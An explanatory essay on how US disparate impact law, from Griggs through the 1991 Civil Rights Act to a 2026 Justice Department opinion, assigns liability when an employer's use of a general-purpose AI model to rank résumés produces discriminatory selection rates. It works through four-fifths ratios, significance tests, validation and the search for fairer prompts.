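# Disparate impact law and general-purpose AI models: who is responsible when a deployer's decisions discriminate

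## What is disparate impact, and who is who when a general-purpose model is used?

Disparate impact is a doctrine of United States civil rights law that lets people challenge a rule, test or other practice that looks neutral but harms one protected group more than others, without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. The doctrine developed around employers that gave a fixed test to their own applicants. Employers, landlords and lenders can now make the same decisions with a general-purpose model, which is an AI model, such as a large language model, built for many tasks rather than one kind of decision. When the results are discriminatory, courts and legislatures have to decide whether the company that trained the model or the company that used it to reject applicants is responsible, even though the first knows nothing about the applicants and the second knows little about the training.

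Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants for a batch of customer-service jobs. A recruiter pastes the résumés into a general-purpose model. In the prompt, which is the written instruction for the task, the recruiter describes the job and asks for a score from 0 to 100 for each applicant. The employer interviews the 264 people with the highest scores and rejects the rest. The prompt does not mention race or sex, and nobody at the company wants to keep any group out. But 30% of the applicants from one group get an interview, compared with only 21% from another.

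### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

If the recruiter had told the model to prefer men, this would be disparate treatment, which means intentional discrimination because of a protected trait. The UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration, Part 2* (2025) gives the example of an employer who announces that he doesn't like women in the workplace and will hire a man. Our recruiter did nothing like this, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on disparate impact, which the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) defines as "a disproportionate and unjustified negative harm to a group, regardless of intent". Because the harm must be unjustified, a gap between groups is not unlawful in itself, and an employer with a good enough reason for a practice can usually keep it.

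The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case under Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, recounts the case in *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*. A North Carolina power company required a high school diploma and passing marks on two written aptitude tests for any job above the lowest tier. It had introduced the diploma rule in 1955 and the tests on the day Title VII took effect. Black workers, whom the state's schools had long discriminated against, met these requirements at much lower rates than white workers, and the evidence showed no relationship between the requirements and job performance. The Court unanimously struck down the requirements. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory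 in operation", unless "business necessity" warrants them.

The company had an apparent defence in Title VII, which expressly lets employers use a "professionally developed ability test" that nobody designed or intended to discriminate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the statute, had read this to cover only tests that measure something the particular job requires, and the Court agreed. An employer therefore could not justify using a test for the wrong job by showing that professionals had developed it, and the same reasoning extends easily to a professionally developed language model.

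Critics have never accepted that the 1964 text supports any of this. Morenoff (2026) objects that the Court referred to only one provision of Title VII, in a footnote and without explanation. That provision forbids employers to classify workers in ways that would "deprive or tend to deprive" them of opportunities because of race or another listed trait. Supporters read "tend to deprive" as referring to effects, but critics can point to "because of" in the same sentence.

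Congress has since written the doctrine into the statute through the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Act set out the whole test and, as HR-Guide's *EEO* recounts, overturned the part of *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) in which the Supreme Court had required employers only to produce some evidence of business necessity, rather than prove it. Opponents of the doctrine now have to persuade Congress to change the statute or argue that it is unconstitutional. The Justice Department made the constitutional argument in a June 2026 opinion, but the law firm Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* stresses that the opinion does not bind employers.

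### The three steps

The test is in subsection (k) of the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2*. The rejected applicant must first show that the employer "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". This means identifying the practice responsible, not just pointing to an imbalanced workforce, and an applicant who challenges several practices must show the effect of each. But if the applicant shows that the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice, an exception that could matter a great deal for AI. If the employer proves that the practice did not cause the disparity, it does not have to justify the practice.

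Otherwise the burden passes to the employer, which must prove that the practice is both related to the job being filled and "consistent with business necessity". For the résumé scores, that would mean evidence that they measure what the customer-service job requires, or that people with high scores do the job better. Specialists call such evidence validation, and an employer will struggle to produce it for an off-the-shelf model.

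An employer that proves business necessity is still liable if the applicant puts forward a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity, and the employer refuses to adopt it.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) illustrates such an alternative with a hypothetical lending model. A bank predicts default from a borrower's change of last name and number of joint bank accounts, each of which explains half the variation in default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, the other two variables lose all their explanatory power. This shows that they were proxies, neutral-looking variables that predict default only because they stand in for a protected trait. In this hypothetical population, military service is unrelated to marital status. If the bank could replace the proxies with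 a record of military service and predict default just as well, even one extra loan to a divorced applicant would make the new model's impact less disparate, and the bank would have no reason to keep the old one.

Fagan admits that such a clean substitute is unlikely to turn up in practice, and leaves mostly open how much accuracy a lender should have to give up for a fairer model. The plaintiff ordinarily has to find the alternative. Fagan would keep that burden on plaintiffs, provided they can get data to test with, because a defendant has little apparent reason to search diligently for evidence against itself.

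### Working the numbers

Interviews go to 180 of the 600 applicants in group A and 84 of the 400 in group B. The selection rate, which is the share of a group's applicants who pass a given step, is 30% for A and 21% for B.

The quickest check is to divide group B's rate by group A's, which gives 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. Under the 1978 federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, *§ 1607.4*, 2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for a disparity of this kind. Group B would have needed 96 interviews, a rate of 24%, to reach four-fifths of group A's rate. It would have needed 120 to match group A's rate, 36 more than it received.

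The four-fifths rule takes no account of chance, which calls for a second calculation. If group membership had nothing to do with who advanced, both groups would share the overall rate of 264 in 1,000, or 26.4%, and the two observed rates would differ only by luck. The standard error is the typical size of a gap produced by luck alone:

√[0.264 × 0.736 × (1/600 + 1/400)] ≈ 0.0285

The observed gap is 0.09, which is about 3.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, fewer than two times in a thousand. Courts typically ask for a probability below 5%, according to The Leadership Conference, and that corresponds to roughly two standard errors.

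The two measures agree in this case, but they can easily point to different conclusions. If the employer had only 100 applicants, and 18 of 60 advanced from group A and 8 of 40 from group B, the ratio would be lower than before, at 0.67, but the gap would be only 1.1 standard errors and could well be due to chance. If a huge employer had 60,000 applicants in group A and 40,000 in group B, with rates of 30% and 29%, the gap would be 3.4 standard errors and almost certainly real, but the ratio would be 0.97. Under the Guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a ratio above it may still count when the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

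The ratio also depends on the cut-off. If the employer had interviewed 80% of group A and 71% of group B, the same nine-point gap would have given a ratio of 0.89, which the rule would not flag. An employer that interviews only the very highest scorers is much more likely to be flagged than one that uses the same scores to reject only the lowest.

The comparison should include only people qualified for the job. Suppose the job requires a licence, everyone in group A has one, and 100 people in group B do not and were all rejected. Group B's selection rate among qualified applicants is then 84 out of 300, or 28%, and the disparity nearly disappears. Neither calculation can show why group B did worse. The cause could be something the model learned in training, a line in the prompt about unbroken work history, or a real difference in experience. The applicant can use the numbers only to establish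 a case that the employer has to answer.

The Guidelines' "bottom line" concept gives employers some protection. If the hiring process as a whole shows no adverse impact, for example because the interviews that follow the model's ranking offset its disparities, the agencies will not usually examine each step. But this only describes how the agencies use their enforcement discretion, so it doesn't guarantee employers protection from private lawsuits. The Guidelines may not last much longer, since the National Law Review has reported that the EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive portions of them.

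### Which statutes recognise the doctrine

The four-fifths rule covers race, sex and ethnic group in employment, but disparate impact doctrine is broader. The Leadership Conference lists the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Fair Housing Act among the federal statutes that impose liability for unjustified effects, so an older applicant or a rejected tenant may also have a claim. The standards and burdens of proof vary by statute, although most roughly follow Title VII's three steps. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service notes that claims brought directly under the Constitution require intentional discrimination.

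Whether disparate impact applies to credit is contested. The Leadership Conference includes the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in its list, and Fagan's bank example relies on the official commentary to the Act's regulation as it then stood, which applied an effects test to lenders. The federal government now disputes that reading of the Act.

### Developer, vendor, deployer

The employer in the résumé case is the deployer, the party that uses a model or tool to make decisions about people. A landlord screening tenants or a bank screening borrowers would also be a deployer. The developer is the company that trained the general-purpose model and releases it or sells access to it. Often there is also a vendor, which sells deployers a finished decision tool, such as applicant-screening software. The vendor may have built the model inside the tool or may rent one from a developer. The employer in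 our case uses the model without a vendor, so it has more control than most buyers of hiring software.

| What shapes the result | Employer uses the model directly | Employer buys a vendor's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Developer |
| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Usually the developer | Developer, sometimes the vendor too |
| Prompt | Employer | Mostly the vendor; the employer may add a job description |
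| Cut-off score | Employer | Employer, within the options the tool offers |
| Human review | Employer | Employer |

The division is not always this neat. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, and anyone with the skill and hardware can retrain one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* that users can also change the sampling settings, which control how random a model's answers are, and that this alone can change how fairly the model behaves.

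Zollo and colleagues think the résumé case is among the easier ones legally. If an employer uses a language model to decide who gets an interview, the output is a decision about a job opportunity, so the ordinary disparate impact test applies, much as it would to older screening software. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) had likewise discussed AI selection tools under existing Title VII requirements. Liability in the United States has traditionally fallen on the deployer because it makes the decision, though Zollo and colleagues see signs in recent cases that developers may be liable too. They use "developer" for whoever designs a system, so they do not distinguish the seller of a hiring tool from the company that trained the underlying model.

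### A doctrine built for one employer and one test

An effects test is attractive when nobody can see inside the system. The Leadership Conference's *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) argues that the doctrine exposes hidden barriers in a decision system without requiring a plaintiff to find a motive. That seems right for the first step. An applicant who has the selection rates can begin to make a case without knowing anything about neural networks, though the rest of the test is more difficult.

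The applicant has to identify the "particular employment practice." This was easy with Duke Power, which had a diploma rule and two tests. In the résumé case, the practice might be the model, the prompt, the cut-off or some combination. An expert could rerun the same résumés with a different prompt to see how much of the gap goes away, if the employer kept its records and the developer still offers that version of the model. If the parts cannot be separated, the exception for inseparable processes should help the applicant by treating the whole process, including the developer's part, as the employer's single practice.

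The model also fits poorly with the idea of a test. The Guidelines call for employers to administer and score selection procedures "under standardized conditions", but a language model with randomness in its settings may score the same résumé differently each time. Under the Guidelines, evidence good enough to support a pass/fail screen may also not be good enough to support a ranking, which is what our employer used. Business necessity concerns the position in question, but a developer that sells one model to hospitals, warehouses and law firms isn't designing it for a particular position.

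When many small employers use the same model, their combined results can show a disparity that is not statistically significant at any one of them. In the earlier example, a small employer advanced 18 of 60 applicants from one group and 8 of 40 from another, a gap that proves nothing by itself. If ten such employers use the same model and get the same results, the combined rates are 180 of 600 and 80 of 400, and the gap is 3.5 standard errors. No single employer has the combined figures, and the developer probably doesn't either, since it does not know which applicants belong to which group or who got an interview. Where an employer's own figures are too small to be reliable, the Guidelines permit evidence from a procedure "used in the same manner in similar circumstances elsewhere". That worked for a printed test, but ten employers who each write their own prompts are arguably not using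 the model in the same manner.

Finally, the person being sued may be unable to fix the problem. An employer that discovers a ratio of 0.70 cannot just lower the cut-off for group B, because the U.S. Code forbids adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Discarding the results is also risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had violated Title VII by discarding test results to avoid a disparate impact, without a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise have been liable. The employer can change the prompt or the cut-off for everybody, or switch to another model. If the problem is in the training data, only the developer can fix it at the source, but Title VII's prohibitions name employers, employment agencies, labour organisations and training programmes. On its face, the text does not cover a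 company that merely sells access to a model.

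## Is the deployer liable for a model it did not build?

Title VII plainly covers an employer that uses a model to evaluate applicants, though it may not cover a company that merely sells access to one. An employer is liable when it "uses" a practice with an unjustified disparate impact, even if someone else built the tool, as with the aptitude tests in *Griggs v. Duke Power*.

Lawyers often cite footnote 33 of *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) as Supreme Court authority that employers cannot outsource discrimination. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a pension plan discriminated by sex when it made women contribute 14.84% more than men because women live longer on average. The Court added that an employer could lawfully set aside equal contributions and let each retiree buy an annuity on the open market. In the footnote, the Court explained that Title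 VII mainly governs relations between employees and their employer, not third parties, but warned that an employer could not avoid its responsibilities by "delegating discriminatory programs to corporate shells".

That is weak support for a rule about hiring software. An AI developer with millions of customers is not a corporate shell, and the case concerned disparate treatment rather than disparate impact, because the pension plan openly treated women differently.

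In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), Arizona had invited insurers to bid for its retirement plan, picked several, and let employees choose among them. Every insurer it picked paid women a smaller monthly annuity than men who had made the same contributions. The state argued that the annuities reflected what was available on the open market. Five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument and held that an employer that adopts such a scheme violates Title VII "regardless of whether third parties are also involved in the discrimination". An employer that cannot find a fair supplier has to provide the benefit itself or not offer it at all.

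*Norris* was a disparate treatment case too, and it was about pay, not hiring. But if an employer is responsible for an insurer's sex-based tables, it would be odd to excuse an employer for a ranking that it ordered, configured and acted on.

A supplier's assurance does little to protect a deployer from liability. Under the Uniform Guidelines, a seller's promotional literature, testimonials and credentials cannot replace evidence that a procedure is valid. The EEOC took a similar view of vendors' AI tools in 2023 guidance, but withdrew that guidance in January 2025 (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). Some states have since made their own rules against defendants blaming the AI.

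An employer can use a contract to recover some of the cost of a discrimination suit. Chang notes that Workday, a large vendor of hiring software, already negotiates indemnity clauses with its customers to settle who pays if an applicant sues. Such a clause doesn't stop the applicant from suing the employer, and a small firm that accepts a developer's standard terms online may not get one. If the employer downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own machines, Chang would hold the employer liable, not the model's publisher.

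Good faith can matter to the remedy. The Supreme Court refused to order refunds in *Manhart*, partly because sensible pension administrators might have assumed that their plans were lawful. But courts presume that victims of discrimination should be compensated, and the absence of bad faith alone does not rebut that presumption. After years of publicity about biased hiring software, an employer would struggle to claim that it was taken by surprise.

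### Which part of the process is the "practice"?

The rejected applicant in the résumé example takes a risk by blaming the model alone, because the same model might produce no disparity with a different prompt. The prompt and the cut-off are easier to challenge because the employer chose both, but neither has any effect without the model's scores.

The most natural choice is the ranking step as a whole. The leading case on challenging one step of a longer process is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut required candidates for permanent supervisor posts to pass a written exam before it would consider them further. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with almost 80% of the 259 white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state had already set the pass mark below the average score, apparently to reduce the disparity. Four Black employees who had failed the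 exam sued. The state then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates, and argued that this result was a complete defence.

The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Title VII protects individuals, so promoting other Black candidates did not justify the state's use of an irrelevant test to exclude these four. In the résumé example, suppose the employer then hires 36 people from group A and 24 from group B, or 6% of each group's applicants. The 316 people in group B who never got an interview could still challenge the ranking.

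*Teal* fits this employer well because the employer's cut-off, like the exam in *Teal*, was a pass-fail barrier. If recruiters had read every résumé and treated the score as one factor among several, an applicant would have more trouble showing that the score caused the disparity. But the doctrine would still apply if people made the final choice, since the Supreme Court held in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that disparate impact analysis also covers subjective decisions.

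An employer might still insist that the applicant break the ranking step into its parts, arguing that the exception for inseparable processes does not apply because anyone can change the prompt without changing the model. The applicant can reply that the prompt and the model don't contribute separately to a score. A new prompt that narrows the gap between groups by five points with this model might do nothing with another. The applicant's reply seems stronger, because the employees in *Teal* challenged an examination and nobody asked them to identify the questions that had caused the disparity.

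The current Justice Department would require more of plaintiffs. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, says in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026) that plaintiffs must show, even in their first court filings, that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, rather than external factors or the employer's other practices. An applicant who has received only a rejection email usually doesn't know what the prompt was, or even that the employer used a model.

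### Validating a model for a job

Once the applicant shows a disparity, the employer must prove that its ranking is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Guidelines treat a procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, and they recognise three kinds of evidence of validity.

Content validation shows that the procedure is a representative sample of the work. A typing test for a typist is the standard example, and for customer service the sample might be a simulated call with an angry customer. A résumé score is not a sample of the work. The Guidelines also rule out this approach for broad traits such as aptitude or judgment, which are roughly what a model would measure if asked in general terms to score applicants.

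Criterion-related validation shows that people with higher scores do the job better. The employer could record the model's scores, hire some applicants, and later compare the scores with supervisors' ratings or the number of complaints each person resolved. This is the most promising approach for a language model because nobody has to understand how the model reached its scores, but it requires a lot of employees. With 60 hires, the correlation between score and performance has to be at least about 0.25 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 15 hires, it has to be above 0.5, which would be remarkable for any hiring test. The study also covers only people who scored well enough to get an interview, which tends to hide any relationship between score and performance. The employer could score the résumés of its current staff instead, but its staff may differ from current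 applicants.

For construct validation, the employer must show that the procedure measures some characteristic, such as patience, and that this characteristic is important for doing the job well. Even the first is hard to show with a language model, because a model prompted to look for evidence of patience may produce a score that mostly reflects how well the applicant writes.

An employer that only opened an account and pasted in résumés will have none of this evidence. The Guidelines let employers rely on a validity study done elsewhere if the jobs are similar enough. A specialised vendor may have such a study, but the developer of a general-purpose model has little reason to study call-centre workers. The model's high scores on law exams and coding problems do not show that it can identify good call-centre workers.

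The employer could argue that it doesn't need a formal study. In *Teal*, the Supreme Court repeated the phrase "a manifest relationship to the employment in question" from *Griggs*, which is looser than the Guidelines' technical standards. If the prompt asks for customer-service experience, the employer may say the relationship is obvious. That would justify the prompt, but the employer used the model's scores, so it still has to show that the scores follow the prompt.

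The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would make the defence far easier. It treats selection procedures as presumptively job-related and requires an employer to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The résumé ranking would almost certainly pass. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the Office mischaracterises how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute's text and purpose, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private lawsuits, so an employer that relies on it could still be sued and would need the court to accept the Office's reading.

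### When the model changes

Even a careful validation may not hold once the developer changes the model. Suppose the employer finds a respectable correlation between scores and job performance, and three months later the developer releases a newer model under the same product name. The employer reruns the old batch of résumés with the same prompt, and 50 of the top 264 applicants were not in the top 264 before. The employer can no longer produce the scores that the study validated, and the gap between the groups may also have grown or shrunk.

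The Guidelines say that a validity study can become outdated and mention changes in the job and the labour market as reasons, but they do not prepare employers for changes in the test itself. In 1978 the agencies could reasonably assume that a test would stay the same until its publisher printed a new edition.

If the developer offers fixed versions, the employer can choose one and record it with the prompt and settings. This only postpones the problem, because developers retire old versions. The employer can also keep a standard set of résumés and score them again after any change. But an employer that buys a vendor's tool may not find out that the vendor has switched models unless the contract requires notice.

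An employer that keeps ranking applicants with a model keeps giving them new grounds to sue, even if nobody objected when it adopted the model. In *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed applicants to challenge the city's later use of firefighter exam results, although they had not challenged its original decision to use them.

### A fairer prompt

Suppose the original prompt included an instruction to reward an unbroken work history. The employer replaces that instruction with one to look for experience handling complaints, and runs the same 1,000 résumés again.

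| | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group A interviews | 180 of 600 (30%) | 168 of 600 (28%) |
| Group B interviews | 84 of 400 (21%) | 96 of 400 (24%) |
| Total interviews | 264 | 264 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Gap in standard errors | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The ratio is now above four-fifths, and chance alone could easily produce the remaining gap. The new prompt therefore has a smaller disparity, but to count as a less discriminatory alternative it must also serve the employer's purpose. Interviewing the same number of people is not enough, because a lottery would achieve that too, probably with an even smaller disparity.

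The best evidence would compare how well each prompt's scores predict job performance. If the correlation is 0.30 for the old prompt and close to zero for the new one, the employer has a good reason to keep the old one. If the correlations are 0.30 and 0.29, the difference is too small to detect with any realistic number of hires. Fagan thinks that small losses of accuracy very likely reflect differences in measurement technique, and suggests that lawmakers could cap how heavily a model may rely on proxies instead of arguing over each loss. An employer that has validated neither prompt cannot show that the new one is worse. Strictly speaking, it has already lost at the second step, so the applicant doesn't need to offer an alternative.

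There is some dispute about how good the alternative must be. When the Office of Legal Counsel quotes the statute's third step, it inserts "an equally effective" in square brackets before "alternative employment practice", and it would require plaintiffs to prove equal effectiveness with particular evidence. The employer must also have refused to adopt the alternative. An employer that finds the better prompt itself and switches to it has not refused. It is less clear whether an employer "refuses" a prompt that the applicant's expert first proposes during the lawsuit.

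### How long must an employer search?

Trying another prompt costs very little, so an employer that tested only one can hardly argue that testing more would have been too expensive. But there is no limit to the number of prompts it could try. Firms that train their own models face the same problem, because repeating the training with different random choices can produce a model that is just as accurate but has a smaller disparity. Sceptics object that the search for a less discriminatory option might never end.

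Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a stopping rule. Let *c* be the cost of training one more model and *b* the value of reducing the disparity by one unit. The firm may stop when

*b* × (expected reduction from one more model) ≤ *c*

If another attempt costs $200 and the firm values each percentage point at $1,000, it should continue until it expects the next attempt to gain no more than 0.2 points. The firm cannot know the expected gain, but the paper's algorithm uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit that holds with high probability. The firm could show the result to a court as evidence that it had searched long enough. In the paper's tests, which retrained models on public credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models,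 and in several cases after fewer than ten.

This is encouraging for firms that train models, but an employer with an off-the-shelf model can't retrain it. Hays and colleagues think their method could extend to other choices if the firm can treat them as random draws from a fixed distribution. An employer could draw prompts at random from a list prepared in advance, but rewriting each prompt after seeing the last result would not meet that condition. The method also assumes that every candidate model meets the firm's business needs, which an employer without validation evidence cannot check. The firm also chooses *b*, so one that puts a low value on reducing disparities will be allowed to stop almost immediately.

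The distinction between measured and true disparity also applies to prompts. If the employer tries 40 prompts on one batch of résumés and keeps the one with the smallest measured disparity, that result is probably due partly to luck. Some of the improvement will disappear with the next batch, so the employer should test that prompt on résumés it has not used before.

The law does not specify how many attempts a firm must make to find a less discriminatory alternative. Hays and colleagues read the cases to mean that firms need not bear significant costs but cannot reject an alternative merely because it costs something. Federal housing officials stressed in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", and said in 2023 that some extra cost would not by itself rule out an alternative.

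Lenders have the most experience with these searches. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending unit, and firms typically gave the closest review to the models with the greatest effect on customers. Firms varied widely in how they searched for alternatives. They did this work mainly because financial regulators could send in examiners without waiting for a complaint. The EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints, so employers face much less pressure to search before somebody sues.

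### What the employer cannot see or fix

Some of this is hard for an employer to do. It may not know which applicants belong to which group, since many people decline to answer questions about race. In *Teal* the missing information hardly mattered. Only 15 of the 329 candidates were not identified by race, and nine of them passed. Even if all nine had been Black and the six who failed had been white, the ratio would have risen only from 0.68 to 0.79.

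Online applications can leave much larger gaps in the data. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants in the résumé example leave the question blank, and 53 of them get interviews. Among the rest, the employer interviews 144 of 480 people in group A and 67 of 320 in group B, the same 30% and 21% as before. If all 53 belonged to group B and the other 147 to group A, the true rates would be 23% for A and 32% for B, and the disparity would be reversed. That is very unlikely, but the employer can't rule it out from its own records. It could estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, with some error.

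The employer also cannot inspect the model. Chang points out that customers of hiring vendors cannot see the vendor's proprietary decision rules or supervise them as they operate. But these customers can audit the outputs, change the settings, override individual results or cancel the contract. Someone using a general-purpose model directly can do much the same, and also controls the prompt. These measures are enough to find a disparity and often to reduce it, but not to explain it.

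The most serious difficulty is that trying to fix a disparity can itself be disparate treatment. In *Ricci* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of its firefighters' promotion exams. The Court found that the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate impact suit, because the exams were job-related and the city had no good evidence of an equally valid alternative.

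The employer in the résumé example would be in a better position than New Haven because it prepared badly. It has a ratio of 0.70, no validation and a workable alternative, which make a fairly strong case that it would lose a disparate impact suit. Even so, if it switches prompts after inviting the first 264 people, at least 12 applicants from group A will lose interviews they had been promised, and they could sue as the New Haven firefighters did.

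Choosing the prompt before scoring real applicants is much safer. The majority in *Ricci* accepted that an employer may consider in advance how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. Ten years earlier, in *Hayden v. County of Nassau*, a federal appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a suit by white and Latino officers against a county that redesigned its police entrance exam to reduce adverse impact. By the same reasoning, an employer can test several prompts on old résumés and apply the best one to everybody, but it cannot tell the model to favour group B.

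The Office of Legal Counsel leaves less room for this, arguing that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer can safely drop the line about work history because it doesn't predict performance, but may be liable if it drops the line to narrow the gap. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion has made it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that stops testing will have fewer awkward documents in its files, but a rejected applicant's lawyer can still calculate the ratio from its hiring records.

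## What is left of federal guidance and enforcement?

In May 2023, the EEOC published *Title VII and AI*, a set of questions and answers for employers that use software to choose whom to hire, promote or dismiss. Its examples included résumé scanners, chatbots that question applicants, and video software that rates a person's face and speech. The EEOC told employers that they could be liable for a tool's disparate impact even if a vendor designed the tool or ran it for them.

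The EEOC suggested that employers at least ask the vendor whether it had checked for substantially lower selection rates in any protected group, and whether it had judged the results by the four-fifths rule or by statistical significance. If the vendor expected lower rates for a group, the employer should consider whether the tool was necessary and whether a fairer tool would meet the same need. If the vendor wrongly said there was no gap, the employer could still be liable.

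In the EEOC's worked example, an algorithm scores a personality test taken by 80 white and 40 Black applicants, and 48 white and 12 Black applicants advance. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.5, below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. The gap is 3.1 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The EEOC repeated the Uniform Guidelines' warning that a tool can pass the four-fifths rule and still be unlawful.

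This advice was useful for someone buying a personality test. It would have helped the employer in the résumé example less, because the developer of a general-purpose model has not tested a prompt that the employer wrote last week. An employer that signed up online may also have no one to ask.

None of this was law, because Congress never gave the EEOC power to make binding rules about what Title VII prohibits. Even the agency's formal guidelines can only persuade courts. *Title VII and AI* had even less authority, since it was technical assistance that the chair could issue without a vote of the commissioners. Neither its publication nor its withdrawal in January 2025 changed anyone's legal duties, but the withdrawal left employers without a plain account of how the agency would evaluate their software. The EEOC had also started to act on its views, for instance by filing a brief in 2024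 supporting an applicant who was suing Workday.

### The retreat in 2025

President Trump removed two Democratic commissioners from the EEOC soon after taking office. According to *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority* in Today's General Counsel, this left the agency without a quorum for much of 2025, and it could not vote to rescind its formal guidelines until a new appointment restored the quorum. In the meantime, it could still decide which cases to pursue.

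In April 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and other agencies to deprioritise disparate impact enforcement (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). The order also told the Attorney General and the EEOC's chair to review pending investigations and lawsuits that relied on the doctrine. It claimed, in language the Justice Department later quoted, that disparate impact creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination whenever groups have different outcomes.

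That is a poor description of the three-step test. In the résumé example, an employer with a ratio of 0.70 only has to justify its ranking, and one with a decent validation study would have a good chance of winning. But for an employer with no study, the presumption may be close to insurmountable in practice.

The EEOC moved to drop a lawsuit against the convenience-store chain Sheetz over criminal background checks. In September 2025, it told its staff that by the end of the month they should close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. A charge is the complaint a worker must file with the agency before suing under Title VII. When the EEOC closes one, it sends the worker a notice of the right to sue, and the worker then has 90 days to go to court.

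An applicant whose charge the EEOC closes can therefore still sue, but loses a free investigation by an agency that can subpoena the employer's records. That loss matters more with AI than with a written exam, because an applicant may need an investigator to find out that a model ranked them at all.

The Justice Department went further with Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes with federal funding. In December 2025, it repealed the disparate impact provisions in its Title VI regulations, which could have applied to a grant-funded police force whose software sent patrols disproportionately to Black neighbourhoods. The Supreme Court had held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals could not sue to enforce such rules, so the repeal left nobody able to use them against the department's grant recipients. The Labor Department sent a rule cutting back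 its antidiscrimination regulations to the White House in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026). Other agencies have changed their housing and credit rules.

The administration can't do the same to Title VII, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel itself notes that Congress has never amended Title VI in that way. To weaken the doctrine in employment, the administration needed a new interpretation of Title VII.

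### The June 2026 opinion

Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, asked the Office in February 2026 whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are constitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The Office answered in June that they are not. It rejected the EEOC's interpretation, above all as set out in the Uniform Guidelines, and proposed another under which the provisions can survive. That conclusion is narrower than Bloomberg Government's summary, which said the Office had found disparate impact liability under Title VII unconstitutional.

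The Office starts from the rule that the government may not discriminate by race or push others to do so. In its view, disparate impact liability pushes employers to do so, because nearly every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others, and an employer that fears a lawsuit can protect itself by hiring in rough proportion to race. When a statute raises such a constitutional problem, courts try to find a reading that avoids it. The Office therefore treats a disparity only as evidence of hidden intent, and would hold employers liable only for practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination".

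The idea of using the doctrine to "smoke out" intent comes from Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, the New Haven firefighters case, which no other justice joined. More recent support comes from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). Congress had amended Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to prohibit discriminatory results, but the Supreme Court held that a state is liable under Section 2 only when the circumstances create "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". The Office would read Title VII in much the same way.

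It also quotes the Supreme Court on the need to resolve a tension between disparate impact claims under Title VII and "our colorblind Constitution". The Office added the references to disparate impact and Title VII in square brackets. The original sentence comes from *Allen v. Milligan*, a case about Alabama's congressional districts.

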